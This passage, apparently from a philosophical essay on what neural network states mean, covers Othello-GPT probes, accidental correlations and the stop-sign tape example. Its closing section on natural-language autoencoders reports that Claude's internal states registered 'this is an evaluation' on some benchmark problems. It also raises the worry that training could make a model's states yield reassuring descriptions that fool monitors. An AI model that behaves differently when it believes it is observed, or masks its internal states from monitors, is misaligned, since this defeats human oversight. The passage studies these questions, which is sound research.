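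Wu also cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when familiar associations no longer led to the right answer, even though the logic of the task was the same. Wu doesn't claim this proves the models lack representations. The models tested are now old, and a state can mean something even in a system that reasons badly with it.

### The network that learned Othello

Some of the best-known evidence about what a network's states track comes from Othello-GPT. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained this network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and it hadn't simply memorised games. Every game starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all games that began with one of them out of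 the training data, the network did just as well on those games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are separate programs that take the network's activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

This shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the state of the board, but the probes might be computing that state themselves. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board from it. So the researchers also changed the activations and checked what the network then predicted.

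A simple Othello position shows how such a test works. Players place discs to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. After Black opens with F5, White can play D6, F4 or F6. A researcher could then alter the network's activations so that the probe's output for E5 changes from black to white. If E5 were white, F6 would be illegal, while C5, E3 and G5 would become legal. The network's predictions should change in the same way if it uses the altered activations to keep track of the board, and stay the same if the probe had found something the network doesn't use. In Li and colleagues' tests, the predictions changed to fit the altered boards.

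In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that directions in the network's activations (patterns across many units) encode whether a square is "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Researchers had previously looked for black and white. A disc that stays black is encoded as "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. When Nanda and colleagues changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed accordingly.

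| Square | After F5, with White to move | After D6, with Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | White, so "mine" | White, so "yours" |
| D5 | Black, so "yours" | White, so "yours" |
| E5 | Black, so "yours" | Black, so "mine" |

The disc on E5 doesn't change colour, but it goes from "yours" to "mine". The disc on D5 changes colour and stays "yours".

"Mine" is like "zim", the word for red circles and blue squares. It sounds artificial only if we start with colours and define it as "black on Black's turn or white on White's turn". If a network has separate signals for "mine" and for whose turn it is, no weighted sum of the two can separate black discs from white ones. "Mine" is more useful than colour for predicting moves, because the rules are the same for both players. A theory like Millikan's, on which a signal's meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses it, would therefore support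 reading the signal as "mine", whatever the researchers had in mind when they built their probes.

The state could be about the board or only about the list of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think its accuracy depends on the actual game and not merely on patterns in the text. The two are hard to separate, because an accurate list of moves determines the board. But suppose White answers F5 with F6 and a clerk writes down F4. The disc on E5 is now white on the real board but still black according to the list, so the network's state for E5 is "mine" when it should be "yours". The players will choose their next moves by looking at the real board, so the network will predict those moves less accurately. During training, such states helped the network by matching the board that the next moves depended on, which is a good reason to call this one false.

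The sentence about Australia is different because the writer's mistake also determines the next word. If a computer generated the training games by choosing random legal moves, there was no physical board, so the state could be only about the game that the list describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case, with fixed rules and a clear line between success and failure. They think pre-training gives ordinary language models such states only in limited domains.

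### Finding a signal and showing that the network uses it

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires both kinds of evidence. Part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks the evidence that single units meet both conditions is very weak. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly finds no good reason to believe individual units and weights stand for individual features of the world. The Othello results are compatible with this, because the meaningful states in them were patterns across many units.

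Accidental correlations are also easier to find in larger networks. Suppose researchers test 20 inputs and look for a unit that is on exactly when some yes-or-no property holds. A unit that switches on and off at random has about a one in a million chance of matching the property on all 20. The researchers will almost certainly find no match among 1,000 such units, but they should expect about ten among ten million.

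In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply this worry to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues gave the same inputs to different networks and compared which inputs each network treated as similar. They found more agreement among larger and better networks, and suggested that the networks are converging on a single underlying reality. But Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with the size of the models. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some agreement of a more local kind remained.

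Landau and Keren's main objection would apply even if all the agreement between networks were real. Two networks might treat dogs and wolves as similar and bicycles as different, but this wouldn't settle whether a state they share means "dog", "dog or wolf in bad light" or a certain pattern of pixels, which is the disjunction problem again. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does in a particular task and which other parts of the network use it. That would rule out accidental correlations, because altering a state the network doesn't use shouldn't change its predictions.

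A complete account of a network's mechanism would not always settle what its signals mean. Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that a company trained to make a light blink for photographs of stop signs. Adding a few pieces of coloured tape to a sign, which people would hardly notice, can stop the light from blinking. The network actually responds to a complicated property of the image, S, which nearly all the stop signs in the training photographs had. If the light means "stop sign", the network has made an error, but if it means "S", the network is right not to blink, because the tape has removed S. A complete account of the mechanism would identify S, but we would still have to decide whether the light is supposed to detect S or stop signs.

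### Translating activations into words

A newer kind of tool describes a network's states in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the original's information.

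That doesn't guarantee that the description is a correct translation. The two models are like the Sender and Receiver, who could win every round whether signal A stood for state 1 or state 2. If one model always wrote "mine" instead of "yours", and the other reversed the swap, they would rebuild the activation perfectly even though every description would be false. A complete swap is unlikely because both models have already learned English, but successful rebuilding alone can't rule it out.

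Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as a way to turn the thoughts of Claude, the company's language model, into text. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this text indicated that the model had registered "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Each theory of meaning gives a different condition for that phrase to correctly translate the model's state.

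| What fixes the meaning | When "this is an evaluation" is correct |
|---|---|
| The designers' intentions | Only if they gave the state that meaning |
| Training | If training kept the state because it matched whether the model was in an evaluation |
| What now causes the state | If evaluations produce it and nothing else does |
| What the state now leads to | If it makes the model act in ways that suit an evaluation |

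According to the post, descriptions can contain false claims and can depend on which layer the researchers examine. If the description "this is an evaluation" appears when an ordinary customer asks for help with code, the tool may have mistranslated the model's state, or it may have correctly translated a state that is itself false. Anyone monitoring the model needs to know which happened, because only the second would be a mistake by the model.

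The post also raises the worry that developers might reward a model for activations whose descriptions look harmless. If training gives internal states their functions, this could give the model's states the new function of producing reassuring text.

Researchers can test some of these possibilities by altering the state and seeing whether the model stops acting as if it were in an evaluation. They could also, in principle, investigate the state's history by retraining the model without any evaluations and seeing whether the same state appeared. This kind of experiment is impossible with animals, since nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs in a world without flies.
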